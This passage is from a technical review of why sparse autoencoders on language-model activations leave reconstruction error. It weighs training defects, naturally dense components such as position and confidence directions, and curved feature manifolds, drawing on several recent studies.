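Suppose interference makes the first-token latent fire with strength 2 in the middle of a sentence, and a second latent with the opposite direction also fires with strength 2 and cancels the first. The pair adds nothing to the reconstruction but takes up two of the k active latents. An encoder that left both off would produce the same reconstruction and leave two places for other features. Such a pair would be a clear defect, and removing it would reduce both the number of dense latents and the error.

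The conjecture holds only if the two latents fire on the same tokens. If they fire on different tokens, they can represent the positive and negative values of a single quantity. An SAE needs two latents for that because its activations can't be negative, so a better optimiser should not remove either.

### The wrong number of active latents

The argument about reconstruction error rests mainly on L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE with a different value learns the wrong directions. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice between a sparser code and a somewhat smaller error.

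They first built artificial activations from five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. One feature, f₀, tended to occur together with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions perfectly. When they started an SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8, it moved away, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of f₀. If f₀ instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative.

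A simplified case shows why. Suppose that f₀ has strength 1 when present, and that the SAE has no latent for it. The constant vector c in the decoder can add 0.4f₀ to every reconstruction, which is the best guess without further information. If f₀ is present on 60% of the tokens that contain f₁, the best guess on those tokens is 0.6f₀, and the SAE can supply the missing 0.2f₀ by tilting the latent for f₁ towards f₀. If f₀ is present on 20% of those tokens, the best guess is 0.2f₀, and the SAE can subtract the extra 0.2f₀ by tilting the latent away from f₀. Both tilts lower the reconstruction error, but the latent's direction no longer matches f₁.

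In a larger test with 50 features, of which 11 were active on average, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared two SAEs at an L0 of 5. The trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, while an SAE with exactly the right dictionary had an error of 4.88. Researchers usually choose between SAEs by comparing reconstruction at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct one. Training at an L0 of 18 also mixed features but left many latents correct, whereas training at an L0 of 5 damaged every latent.

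The correct L0 isn't known for real models, so the two researchers looked for an indirect sign of it. If each latent tracks a single feature, most latents should be irrelevant to any given activation, and the activation should have almost no component along their decoder directions. They therefore measured roughly the median component across latents. In the artificial data, this was smallest at the correct L0. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. SAEs with an L0 near 200 also did best on a benchmark of over 100 classification tasks in which the classifier may use only a few latents.

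Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, and the scaling laws at k = 32 use far fewer than 200 active latents. Part of the apparent error floor could therefore come from allowing too few active latents to represent all the features present. In that case, even the correct dictionary leaves an error, and widening it doesn't help.

It is unclear how large that part is. Extending Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 law to k = 200 lowers the floor only from 0.20 to 0.17. The law holds only for small k, and the right L0 for GPT-4 may be well above 200, but nothing in the fit suggests that a moderate increase would remove the floor. There may also be no single right L0, since at an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents in Gemma 2 2B were firing too often and others too rarely.

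Better training might partly solve this problem. A January 2025 update in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a JumpReLU method with a penalty that rises with a latent's strength and then levels off, and a small extra loss that discourages dead latents. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used this method on their artificial data, a wide range of penalty weights produced roughly the correct L0.

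The training data also matter. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) argue that broad data force a fixed number of latents to cover common, generic patterns, which leaves much of the rest in the error. They trained SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 models on 195,000 clinical questions and answers, and these SAEs explained up to 20% more variance. This supports the idea that ordinary SAEs lack capacity for specialised features. It is weaker evidence about the floor, since text from one field plausibly contains fewer features and is easier to reconstruct at any width.

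### Where the two remedies conflict

The fixes for the two problems conflict. Raising L0 towards 200 should reduce both feature mixing and reconstruction error, but SAEs with more active latents also have more dense ones. A frequency penalty can reduce the number of dense latents, but it may split them. Gemma Scope 2 combines such a penalty with target L0 values between 10 and 150, all below the estimate for Gemma 2 2B, though the right value for Gemma 3 may differ.

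The artificial data of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also show that dense latents are not always defects of training. In their larger test, the most common feature was present in 34.5% of samples and the rarest in 5%, so about 40 of the 50 features were dense by the usual 10% definition. With the correct L0, the SAE learned every one of them exactly. A penalty that kept all latents below 10% would have prevented this.

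## The second view: some components of activations are dense by nature

In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, most latents were dense because the features were common. Sun and colleagues argue that real language models also contain such features, because some information matters at every token. For example, a model has to track how far into a sentence it is to predict the full stop. It might store this information along the same direction in every activation, and an SAE that learns that direction will have a latent that fires constantly.

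Part of the evidence for this view is a retraining experiment, in which a new SAE learned very few dense latents from activations that had the subspace of the original SAE's dense latents removed. The rest is the geometry of the dense latents and a catalogue of what they track.

### A dense part plus a sparse sum

The argument implies a different model of activations from the purely sparse one:

x ≈ c + z₁u₁ + … + zᵣuᵣ + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …

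The strengths aⱼ are nonnegative and mostly zero, as before. The new terms are r dense directions u₁, …, uᵣ, with r much smaller than the number of dimensions n. Their strengths z₁, …, zᵣ can be positive or negative and are far from zero on a large share of tokens.

If r is 20 and an SAE has 32 active latents, representing the whole dense part can leave as few as 12 for everything else.

An SAE also can't use sparsity to identify the individual dense directions. Suppose two dense quantities lie along the perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂. An SAE could instead learn (u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (u₁ − u₂)/√2, and reconstruct the same activations with about as many active latents. For two rare features, the same rotation would be less sparse, because a token with only one of the features would need two active latents instead of one. Sun and colleagues concede that dense latents may span the right subspace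 without lining up with the model's own directions. A dense latent can therefore be uninterpretable even when the subspace is meaningful, and a reader raised a similar objection to the frequency penalty.

Whether a dense component produces dense latents at all depends on how many dimensions it occupies. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, derive this for an activation with two parts, av + bg. Here v is a fixed direction, and g is a random vector that spreads evenly over d other directions and has an average squared length of 1. They assume a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each of the d + 1 directions. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the latent for v fires with strength a − λ/2. The squared length that the code recovers from the spread-out part is on average at most

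b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√d/(2b)

For a = b = 1, λ = 0.2 and d = 1,000, the latent for v keeps 0.9 of its strength of 1. Since u = 3.16, the code recovers less than 0.2% of the spread-out part, although both parts are equally strong. A TopK code with k = 32 recovers about 20% of the spread-out part by direct calculation, and Ma and colleagues' upper bound for it is 55%.

So a dense component that occupies a few directions should appear as dense latents, while one that occupies hundreds should mostly end up in the reconstruction error. A wider dictionary wouldn't recover the larger component, since the dictionary in this calculation already contains every direction. Dense structure could explain both the dense latents and part of the error floor, though the calculation doesn't show that real activations contain a high-dimensional dense part.

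### Why one signed quantity takes two latents

Let t be a quantity that the model stores along a direction u, such as position in the sentence relative to the middle. A latent with direction u can reconstruct t = 2 perfectly but has to stay off at t = −2. This leaves a squared error of 4 unless a second latent with direction −u fires with strength 2.

One latent could reconstruct tu alone if the decoder's constant c included −3u and the latent fired with strength t + 3. But it would then have to fire on almost every token, even where t is near zero. The pair is sparser because at most one of its latents needs to fire on each token, and neither needs to when t is near zero.

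Each latent in the pair still fires often. If t follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each latent fires when its value exceeds 0.5, each is active on 31% of tokens and the pair loses only 3% of the variance of t. Bringing both latents below the 10% cutoff requires a threshold of 1.28, which increases the loss to 35%.

Sun and colleagues measure this pairing with an antipodality score. With eᵢ for the encoder row of latent i and dᵢ for its decoder direction, the score is

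sᵢ = the largest value of cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ) over all other latents j

If a latent's best partner has cosine similarities of −0.95 for the encoder and −0.97 for the decoder, the score is 0.92. Two near-identical latents would also score highly, but the researchers found that scores near 1 occurred only when both similarities were close to −1.

The score rises strongly with firing frequency. Most dense latents, especially those that fire on over 30% of tokens, score above 0.9. The trend holds for a TopK SAE on GPT-2 small, a TopK SAE on Gemma 2 2B, and JumpReLU SAEs on two layers of Gemma 2 2B. An earlier workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, reported that dense latents typically form such pairs.

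Two latents in a pair can cancel each other only if they fire on the same tokens, and the encoder half of the score helps to settle whether they do. If their encoder rows are exactly opposite, e and −e, their encoder values are e·x + b₁ and −e·x + b₂. These always add up to b₁ + b₂, so both latents can fire on the same token only if the sum of their offsets exceeds the sum of their thresholds. Brian Chen and Josh Batson of Anthropic describe the pairs in both papers as firing on different tokens, as they would if each pair represented the positive and negative values of one quantity.

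The pairing doesn't show what the quantity is or whether the model uses it. A direction with high variance and no function would produce the same geometry.

### A catalogue of dense latents

To find out what the quantities are, Sun and colleagues examined Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents, one for each layer of Gemma 2 2B. They sorted the dense latents into six classes with automatic tests:

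| Class | What the latents track | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation with that distance above 0.4 or below −0.4 |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, proper nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Part of speech predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, share a first character |
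| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on the output | More than 0.2 of the encoder row lies in the ten directions that the output layer uses least |
| Context-binding | Whichever topic is active in the current text | More than 75% of steering changes go in the intended direction |
| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | Cosine similarity with PC1 above 0.75 |

Latents that track position fit the argument best. On 5,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each, the researchers measured the component of the activation along each latent's decoder direction and correlated it with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the beginning of the text. They used this component rather than the latent's firing because they suspected that the direction encodes position even when the latent is below its threshold. Latents that track distance from the beginning of the text occur throughout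 the model. One paragraph latent did not respond to newlines that the researchers had inserted as formatting, so it appears to track real paragraph breaks rather than the newline character. Sentence and paragraph latents are harder to tell apart because newlines often follow full stops.

Meaningful-word latents are also dense because such words make up a large part of any text, but they match their category less closely. On about 200,000 tokens from the Brown Corpus, a collection of English texts with part-of-speech labels, predicting that a latent fires on every meaningful word and no other token gave an AUC of about 0.8 for many dense latents in early layers. For a yes-or-no predictor like this one, the AUC averages the percentage of tokens activating the latent that are meaningful words and the percentage of remaining tokens that are not. At 0.8, much of the latent's behaviour has some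 other cause. Narrower categories mostly did worse, and verbs alone predicted firing poorly.

The alphabet latents are a borderline case. The final layer has 114 of them, but only 21 are dense, and those make up 20% of the layer's dense latents. The dense examples that Sun and colleagues list fire on 11% to 16% of tokens, just above the cut-off. Other alphabet latents fire less often, such as one for tokens that begin with "br", which fires on 0.6% of tokens. The researchers attribute this range to feature splitting, where an SAE divides a broad feature into narrower ones. Because the alphabet signal comes in both common and rare versions, it is weaker evidence for a separate dense part of activations than a signal like position, which has a value at every token.

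### Latents that regulate the model's confidence

The nullspace latents provide the best causal evidence in the catalogue. In its last step, a model multiplies the residual stream by the unembedding matrix to give every token in the vocabulary a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Some directions of the residual stream barely affect these scores. To find them, Sun and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to rank directions by how strongly the matrix amplifies them, and took the ten it amplifies least.

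At the final layer, only 0.4% of the SAE's latents have more than 0.2 of their encoder row in this small subspace. Three quarters of those are dense, and they make up 40% of the layer's dense latents. Their activations are hard to interpret by reading text, and most of the tokens they promote were rare in the model's training data.

Such a direction can still affect the output through RMSNorm, a step just before the unembedding that divides the residual stream by its overall size. A large component in an otherwise unused direction increases that size, so the division shrinks everything else. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 4 and 0, which gives the first a probability of 98%. If an added component doubles the size of the residual stream, the scores fall to 2 and 0, and the probability falls to 88%. The top token stays the same, but the prediction is less certain. Every prediction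 has some degree of certainty, so a direction that adjusts it would be dense.

To test this, the researchers set the residual stream's component along each latent's decoder direction to a constant and measured the entropy of the model's predictions, which is higher when the model is less certain. Doing this for some nullspace latents changed the entropy far more than doing it for 50 randomly chosen latents. Removing the direction of the most influential pair made the model more certain. When they repeated this while holding the RMSNorm divisor at its original value, most of the effect disappeared, as expected from the mechanism. The pair's combined activation also correlates strongly with the entropy.

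This result is hard to reconcile with the view that dense latents are only training defects, because the intervention acts on the model's own activations and the effect occurs through a known part of the model. However, the result covers only a few latents. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, and Sun and colleagues can only speculate about what they do.

### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

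In the middle layers, some dense latents stay active over long runs of tokens. Each seems to have a specific subject within one text, but the subject differs from text to text. In one article, a pair at layer 12 separates facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another, the same pair separates healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that these directions act as registers that hold the current topic rather than represent a fixed concept.

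They tested this by steering, which means changing activations while the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the passages in it that activated each latent in a pair. The model then continued the text once normally and once for each latent. For each steered continuation, they removed the pair's subspace and added that latent's direction at twice its earlier strength. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged whether each continuation was closer to one latent's passages or the other's, or whether it was unclear. They measured success by how many of the judgements that changed under steering changed in the intended direction.

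For several pairs, over 75% of the changed judgements were right, including 76.5% for one pair at layer 12 and 81.5% for one at layer 13. If steering had no specific effect, about half should be right. Each pair had at least 40 changed judgements, so chance alone would produce 75% roughly once in a thousand tries.

The claim that the meaning depends on the text rests on how often the judge found cases unclear. For the best pairs, it found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when shown passages from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts. But a continuation of an article about casinos will rarely resemble passages about healthcare, even if the latent stands for something abstract that both articles share. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a general feature that is hard to describe. I think the experiment shows that these directions influence what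 the model writes about, but leaves open whether they bind to topics.

If these latents do bind to different concepts in different texts, low automatic interpretability scores would not indicate a defect, because no single explanation would fit such a latent in every text.

### The first principal component

Sun and colleagues found that one antipodal pair of dense latents consistently reconstructs most of PC1, but that the other dense latents don't lie mainly in the top five principal components. Their result only partly supports the earlier paper *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, which reported that dense latents align with the principal directions of variance. Gao and colleagues had feared that dense latents might simply reconstruct the largest principal components in SAEs with many active latents.

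The number of latents that align with PC1 changed little with the SAE's width or L0. This suggests that these latents come from the activations rather than from one choice of training settings. But they have no clear interpretation, so calling them "dense by nature" means only that the variance exists in the activations.

### Across layers

Sentence, paragraph and meaningful-word latents are mostly in the early layers, context-binding latents in the middle layers, and alphabet and nullspace latents in the last layers.

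Sun and colleagues also compared the subspaces spanned by each layer's densest latents, those that fire on over 20% of tokens. They measured the median angle between the subspaces for each pair of layers, where 0° means complete overlap and 90° means almost none. Layers 0 to 4 share one subspace and layers 10 to 22 share another, while the last few layers differ from both. The subspaces spanned by randomly chosen rare latents were nearly perpendicular for every pair of layers. Each layer has its own SAE, so unrelated training accidents would not produce the agreement among dense latents, but a bias in the training method towards high-variance directions could.

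The number of dense latents is stable from layer 5 to layer 23 and rises in the last two layers. The early layers have brief spikes in the number of latents that fire on 5% to 20% of tokens. Sun and colleagues attribute these spikes to variability in SAE training, so they partly accept the first view for latents near the threshold.

*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* is more qualified than its title suggests. Its six classes cover less than half of the dense latents, and the researchers suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The catalogue also comes almost entirely from one model, with a single SAE width and sparsity at each layer.

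### Dense features in a transcoder

Chen and Batson's April 2025 note from Anthropic extends the evidence to cross-layer transcoders. These resemble SAEs, but they predict what the model's MLP layers (the blocks between its attention layers) will add to the residual stream, rather than reconstructing an activation. Chen and Batson's transcoder had 30 million features, and they inspected the ten that fired most often.

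Chen and Batson found plausible interpretations for six of the ten dense features. Many of the ten concern tokenisation or grammar, including features for content words, newlines, commas, tokens that are unlikely to end a sentence, and tokens that might end a sentence or clause. Chen and Batson suspected that all ten have some interpretable role, because training had not split these broad features into many rarer ones even with 30 million features available. Their interpretations are informal observations, and they did not run the kind of tests that Sun and colleagues ran.

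The dense transcoder features didn't form antipodal pairs. The features for content words, newlines and commas had cosine similarities of about 0.5 with each other. The two features closest to opposite in meaning, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a similarity of only −0.14. Chen and Batson see no reason to expect pairs here, because a transcoder feature describes a computation rather than a position along a line. Antipodal pairs therefore seem to come from forcing a signed quantity into nonnegative latents, and dense features can be interpretable without forming pairs.

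### Giving dense content its own channel

If activations have a dense part, an obvious remedy is to represent it separately and apply the sparsity penalty only to the rest. Tasissa, Theodosis and colleagues (2020), in *Towards improving discriminative reconstruction via simultaneous dense and sparse coding*, studied this idea for images before anyone applied SAEs to language models. In the notation used here, their model is

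x = Az + Bf

where A has a few columns and z is dense, while B has many columns and f is sparse.

The split has to be unique to mean anything. If one of B's columns lies inside the subspace that A spans, any amount can move from f to z without changing x. Tasissa and colleagues prove that the split is unique when the two parts are different enough. Let r be the dimension of A's subspace, s the number of active entries in f, and μ the largest overlap between unit vectors in perpendicular bases for the two parts. For a known set of active entries, and with z restricted to components that affect x, it is sufficient that

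s < 1/(√r × μ)

For r = 25 and μ = 0.02, this guarantees a unique split for up to nine active entries. Typical SAEs have dozens of active entries, so the guarantee doesn't cover them, though a unique split may still exist. The theorem also takes A and B as given, whereas an interpretability researcher has to learn both.

Their experiments suggest that the dense and sparse parts have different roles. They trained a network with 25 dense and 375 sparse columns on images of handwritten digits. The dense columns were 6% of the total. They made up 28% of the 50 columns most important for reconstruction, but none of those most important for recognising the digit. On noisy photographs, the dense part captured smooth areas and the sparse part captured edges.

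When a comparison network with no dense channel could learn a separate threshold for each filter, it developed a few dense filters with low thresholds and many sparse ones. It also removed noise as well as the network with the dense channel, or slightly better, at three of four noise levels. JumpReLU SAEs also learn a separate threshold for each latent, so their few dense latents could have the same origin. The comparison also shows that a network can reconstruct dense content well without a dedicated channel, as long as the training method lets some latents fire often.

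In *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, Deng, Jin and colleagues added a dense channel alongside an ordinary SAE on layer 12 of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The channel is a linear bottleneck that compresses the activation to 24 numbers and expands it again, with no sparsity constraint. Adding it reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. At the same sparsity, the remaining latents also did better on tests of whether a few latents can identify a concept and whether changing them affects only that concept.

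A frequency penalty also removes dense latents, so the drop by itself doesn't distinguish the two views. The small size of the channel is more informative. Most of what the dense latents represented evidently fits into 24 signed dimensions, which an SAE would need up to 48 latents to represent. However, the 24 numbers are active on every token, so if the sparsity measure doesn't count them, the SAE with the bottleneck has more capacity than the ordinary SAE.

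The absorbed component largely coincides with the top principal components and a few dimensions with unusually large values. Removing it multiplied the model's prediction loss by 7.5, compared with 2.8 for removing the top 24 principal components. Deng and colleagues call the two subspaces nearly identical, so either the small difference between them matters a great deal or the two removals differ in some other way. Removing the 787 sparse latents most aligned with the component multiplied the loss by only 2.9. Deng and colleagues conclude that ordinary dictionaries store this content redundantly across many latents. Delisle and Tan tested an even narrower channel, for the first principal component alone.

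### Separating what the context predicts

*Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) separates dense from sparse content differently. An SAE's loss treats the features at one token as independent of those at the next, but a topic or scene in text persists for many tokens. Lubana and colleagues found that activations from the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation, and that the number of dimensions activations occupy grows with position in the text. This growth is a problem for any method that assumes the same sparsity at every token.

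Temporal Feature Analysis splits each activation into a predictable part and a novel part. An attention layer builds the predictable part from earlier activations, with no sparsity constraint. A standard TopK or BatchTopK encoder then represents the novel part. The dense part is whatever can be predicted from context, so it need not lie in a fixed low-dimensional subspace.

On Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part tracked slow changes in the text. Its similarity to the slowly changing half of the activations was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, against about 0.35 for ordinary SAE codes. In 50 stories with clear scene boundaries, the predictable codes of tokens were much more similar within a scene than between scenes. SAE codes showed this pattern only weakly. The predictable codes also matched the correct reading of sentences such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is the verb, while SAE codes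 matched the misleading reading. Some of the slow change is built in, because a weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly whatever the activations contain.

The predictable part supplies 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but on its own explains only 11% to 17% of the variance. Much of it must therefore be nearly constant across tokens, which adds to an activation's length but not to its variance.

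The separate channel barely reduced the reconstruction error. Temporal Feature Analysis explained 73% of the variance on stories, 79% on web text and 75% on code, while a BatchTopK SAE explained 72%, 79% and 75%. If the SAE's leftover error were mostly dense content that persists through a text, the attention layer should have captured much of it.

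## The third view: the leftover is curved or nonlinear structure

On the third view, much of what SAEs fail to reconstruct comes from features that lie on curves or surfaces, or from structure that doesn't lie in any small set of directions. A curved feature doesn't have to be dense. The day of the week matters in few texts, but its seven values form a cycle, which a single direction can't represent well.

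The curves are well documented. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), Bhalla, Fel and colleagues ran 420 short prompts, each naming a time and a day, through Llama 3.1 8B and recorded the last token's activation after layer 19. In the leading principal components, the days formed a circle. When the researchers moved an activation in small steps from the Wednesday average to the Thursday average, the model's probabilities for the day names changed smoothly. They also found that years lay along a helix and temperatures along a line. A curve or surface like this, on which position encodes a value, is called a feature manifold.

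### Tiling a circle

Suppose the days lie on a circle of radius 1. Two opposite pairs of latents, along the two axes of the circle's plane, can reconstruct every point exactly with at most two latents active. Alternatively, the SAE can tile the circle, spreading latents evenly around it and using only the nearest one for each point. A point at an angle θ from its nearest latent then has a squared error of sin²θ. The average error is 18% of the squared length with 4 latents, 5.0% with 8, 1.3% with 16 and 0.3% with 32, so each doubling removes less error than the one before.

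Adding latents to tile a manifold reduces the error much more slowly when the manifold has more dimensions. With q latents on an s-dimensional manifold, the squared error falls roughly as q to the power −2/s. Doubling the number of latents therefore cuts the squared error by about 75% on a circle, but by only about 16% on an eight-dimensional manifold.

Tiling makes the code sparser, even though four latents already reconstruct the circle exactly. On a unit circle, the four-latent code has an L1 norm of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, or 1.27 on average, while a single latent pointing straight at the activation gives an L1 norm of 1. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and observed this tiling. The total loss fell slightly as they added latents, and levelled off only after dozens.

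*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) generalises the argument to any data. If two latents with different directions reconstruct an activation, one latent aligned with their sum does so equally well with a lower L1 penalty. With unlimited width, the best dictionary therefore has a separate latent for every direction in which data points lie from the decoder's constant c. Latents stop splitting at that point, or earlier if the leftover at every token is already shorter than a length set by the penalty weight. The reconstruction error of an L1-trained SAE can thus have a true floor that comes from shrinkage, not curvature.

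### Where the latents go

A real SAE has a limited number of latents to divide among many features. Michaud and colleagues modelled this choice by adapting Ari Brill's account of how neural networks allocate capacity. They assume that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces, so that the total loss is a sum over features:

loss = p₁L₁(q₁) + p₂L₂(q₂) + …, with q₁ + q₂ + … = m

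Here pᵢ is the share of tokens on which feature i is present, qᵢ is the number of latents the feature receives, and Lᵢ(qᵢ) is the loss the feature causes when present. Features are ranked from most to least frequent, and pᵢ falls as i^(−(1 + α)).

If every feature is a single direction, one latent captures it fully, and a second latent for the same feature doesn't reduce the loss. The best SAE with m latents therefore learns the m most common features, and the part of the loss that more width can remove falls as m⁻ᵅ. The scaling law then reflects only how quickly features become rare.

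On a manifold, further latents keep helping. If the loss falls as q to the power −β, the best allocation gives every feature latents until one more would be worth the same everywhere. What happens as the SAE grows depends on which exponent is larger:

| | β greater than α | β less than α |
|---|---|---|
| Total loss falls as | m⁻ᵅ | m⁻ᵝ |
| Number of features found grows as | m | m to the power (1 + β)/(1 + α) |
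| Share of features found per latent | settles at a constant | tends to zero |

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, an SAE ten times as wide finds only 5.4 times as many features. The remaining latents tile common manifolds more finely.

A single manifold can cause this. Michaud and colleagues simulated an SAE for which only the most common feature was a manifold, with α = 0.5 and β much smaller. With 100 million latents, it found only 3 million features. When β = 0.1 and the manifold already has nearly 100 million latents, another one lowers its loss by about 0.1 × (10⁸)⁻¹·¹, or 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. In the same units, the first latent for the feature of rank i lowers the loss by i⁻¹·⁵, which drops below that value at a rank of about 3.4 million. Beyond that rank, adding a latent to the manifold lowers the loss more than representing a new feature does.

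The loss follows a power law in both regimes, so it has no floor in either. But if some features are single directions and others are manifolds with a small β, the loss curve bends just as it would for a mixture of structure and noise.

### Looking for tiling in real SAEs

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether manifolds absorb most new latents in real SAEs, since nobody knows the true α or β. For hollow spheres with six to eight dimensions, they measured a β of about 0.05 between 100 and 10,000 latents. If the scaling laws of language models reflect how often features occur, α would lie between 0.07 and 0.34. That is larger than the measured β, so manifolds like these would absorb latents. However, the measured loss includes the sparsity penalty, which tiling can't reduce to zero, so the absorption would have to end at some width.

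They also tried to estimate α from how often Gemma Scope latents fire. In two SAEs, firing frequency falls with rank as a power law, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, which they take as rough values of α. But in their own model the exponent is 1 + α, so these slopes would make α negative, which would favour new features over tiling. The estimate is unreliable either way, because tiling would flatten the slope by dividing common features among many rarer latents.

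Their best evidence against the worry comes from synthetic manifolds whose points also varied in length, between 0.5 and 2. Real features plausibly vary in strength like this. With this variation, the SAEs stopped benefiting from more latents at about two per dimension, or one antipodal pair for each axis.

This result may depend on the encoder. The longer points lie on the same rays, so Dorrell's argument still favours tiling. But a ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires when the activation's component along its encoder row exceeds a threshold. Long activations exceed it over a wider range of angles than short ones, so neighbouring tiles overlap for them. A TopK encoder keeps the latents with the largest values, so without offsets the activation's length doesn't affect which latents it keeps. Michaud and colleagues tested only ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs on these manifolds, whereas the GPT-4 scaling law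 comes from TopK SAEs.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for tiling directly. If thousands of latents tile a low-dimensional manifold, many of them must point in nearly the same direction. Few did in Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Some of these SAEs had 10 to 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour exceeded 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined, those neighbours were all dead. Many of the live latents in this group responded to single digits or letters, and they wonder whether training began to tile a manifold with such latents and then killed the redundant ones. This is fairly good evidence against massive tiling of low-dimensional manifolds, though not against modest redundancy.

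### Diluted manifolds in Llama 3.1

Bhalla and colleagues found that more modest redundancy. They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In *capture*, one small group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and reconstructs every point on it.
- In *shattering*, different regions of the manifold activate almost entirely separate latents.
- In *dilution*, the active sets overlap, but no group as small as the manifold's dimension accounts for the whole.

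They first tested TopK SAEs with 512 latents on sums of known manifolds, including circles, spheres and Möbius strips, in 128 dimensions. The SAEs captured the manifolds best with about four active latents. Fewer active latents led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

For layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, they trained five types of SAE with about 33,000 or 66,000 latents and analysed the SAEs that explained over 85% of the variance. For each manifold, they selected the most useful latents one at a time and measured how well the selected group reconstructed it. Reconstruction kept improving until the number of latents was well above the manifold's dimension, then levelled off, which indicates dilution. Individual latents responded to limited parts of a manifold. On the manifold for years, some latents fired on every tenth year and so tracked the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

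The manifolds seem to be a property of the model rather than of any one SAE. When Bhalla and colleagues compared different SAEs, the decoder directions matched only weakly, but the codes for points on a given manifold matched strongly. Statistics on which latents fire together grouped the latents of the same manifold, but cosine similarity between decoder directions did not. A search for near-identical directions, like that of Michaud and colleagues, would therefore miss diluted manifolds.

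All this is more about how SAEs use their latents than about what they fail to reconstruct. An SAE can still reconstruct a diluted circle accurately, and Bhalla and colleagues didn't measure how much of the leftover error comes from manifolds. Their results also leave the effect of width unclear. With 128 active latents, doubling the width changed the variance explained by at most 1.3 percentage points. It lowered the variance explained for two of the four designs that allow the comparison, which again suggests a problem with training.

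### Structure outside any small subspace

A circle of days is curved, but it lies in a plane, and a few latents can span a plane. A harder case would be structure that no small set of directions contains. Engels and colleagues allow for this in an appendix that models an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a remainder, Dense(x). The SAE's error then has three parts:

x − x̂ = Dense(x) + Introduced(x) + features not yet learned

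Dense(x) could be Gaussian noise or nonlinear features. Engels and colleagues cite one example of nonlinear features, the "onion-like" representations that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks. These representations distinguish positions in a sequence by the size of a vector rather than its direction. Engels and colleagues have no example from a large language model.

Introduced(x) is the SAE's error on features it has learned. This error can be nonlinear even if the activation is just a sum of directions, because latents compete to be active under the sparsity constraint. Engels and colleagues did find nonlinear error, but that is compatible with a model that has no nonlinear features.

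### Curvature and the error curve

Zaher and colleagues tested the link between geometry and error most directly. They built 150 synthetic manifolds with 4 to 16 dimensions and varying curvature, and trained TopK SAEs with 32 active latents and widths from 256 to 4,096 on each. The SAEs reconstructed the 13 flat manifolds almost perfectly. Among manifolds with at least seven dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast error fell with width, while curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature was the better predictor of the error left at the greatest width, explaining 51% of the variation compared with 23% for the number of dimensions.

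In Gemma 2 9B, one measure of curvature explained 93% of the variation between layers in the width exponent. Estimates of curvature and dimension also predicted the exponents of layers left out of the fit better than curves based only on depth did. The correlation is striking, but the curvature measure is indirect. It measures how much more variance a flat approximation misses as the neighbourhood around an activation grows. A sparse sum of straight features could also score highly, because a larger neighbourhood contains tokens with more combinations of active features.

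The three views differ on how the error should respond to better training and greater width. If training defects cause the error, better training should reduce it even at the same width. If the cause is a dense component spread over hundreds of directions, extra width should barely reduce the error. If the leftover comes from manifolds, the error should keep falling with width as a slow power law, at a rate that depends on the manifolds' dimensions, while a growing share of the new latents goes to features that the SAE already represents.

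The last prediction is hard to test with error curves alone. With an exponent of 0.05, as on the hollow spheres, a component of the error shrinks by only 22% when the width grows from 131,072 to 16 million latents. Halving it would take a dictionary a million times wider. Over the eightfold range that Koriagin and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, the component would shrink by 10%, a decline that could easily end up in a fit's constant term. Gao and colleagues measured almost the same exponent, 0.04, for pure Gaussian noise. Counting how many distinct features each wider SAE adds would distinguish slow tiling from a true floor better than the error does, but that requires knowing which latents belong to the same manifold.

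## What the reconstruction error is made of

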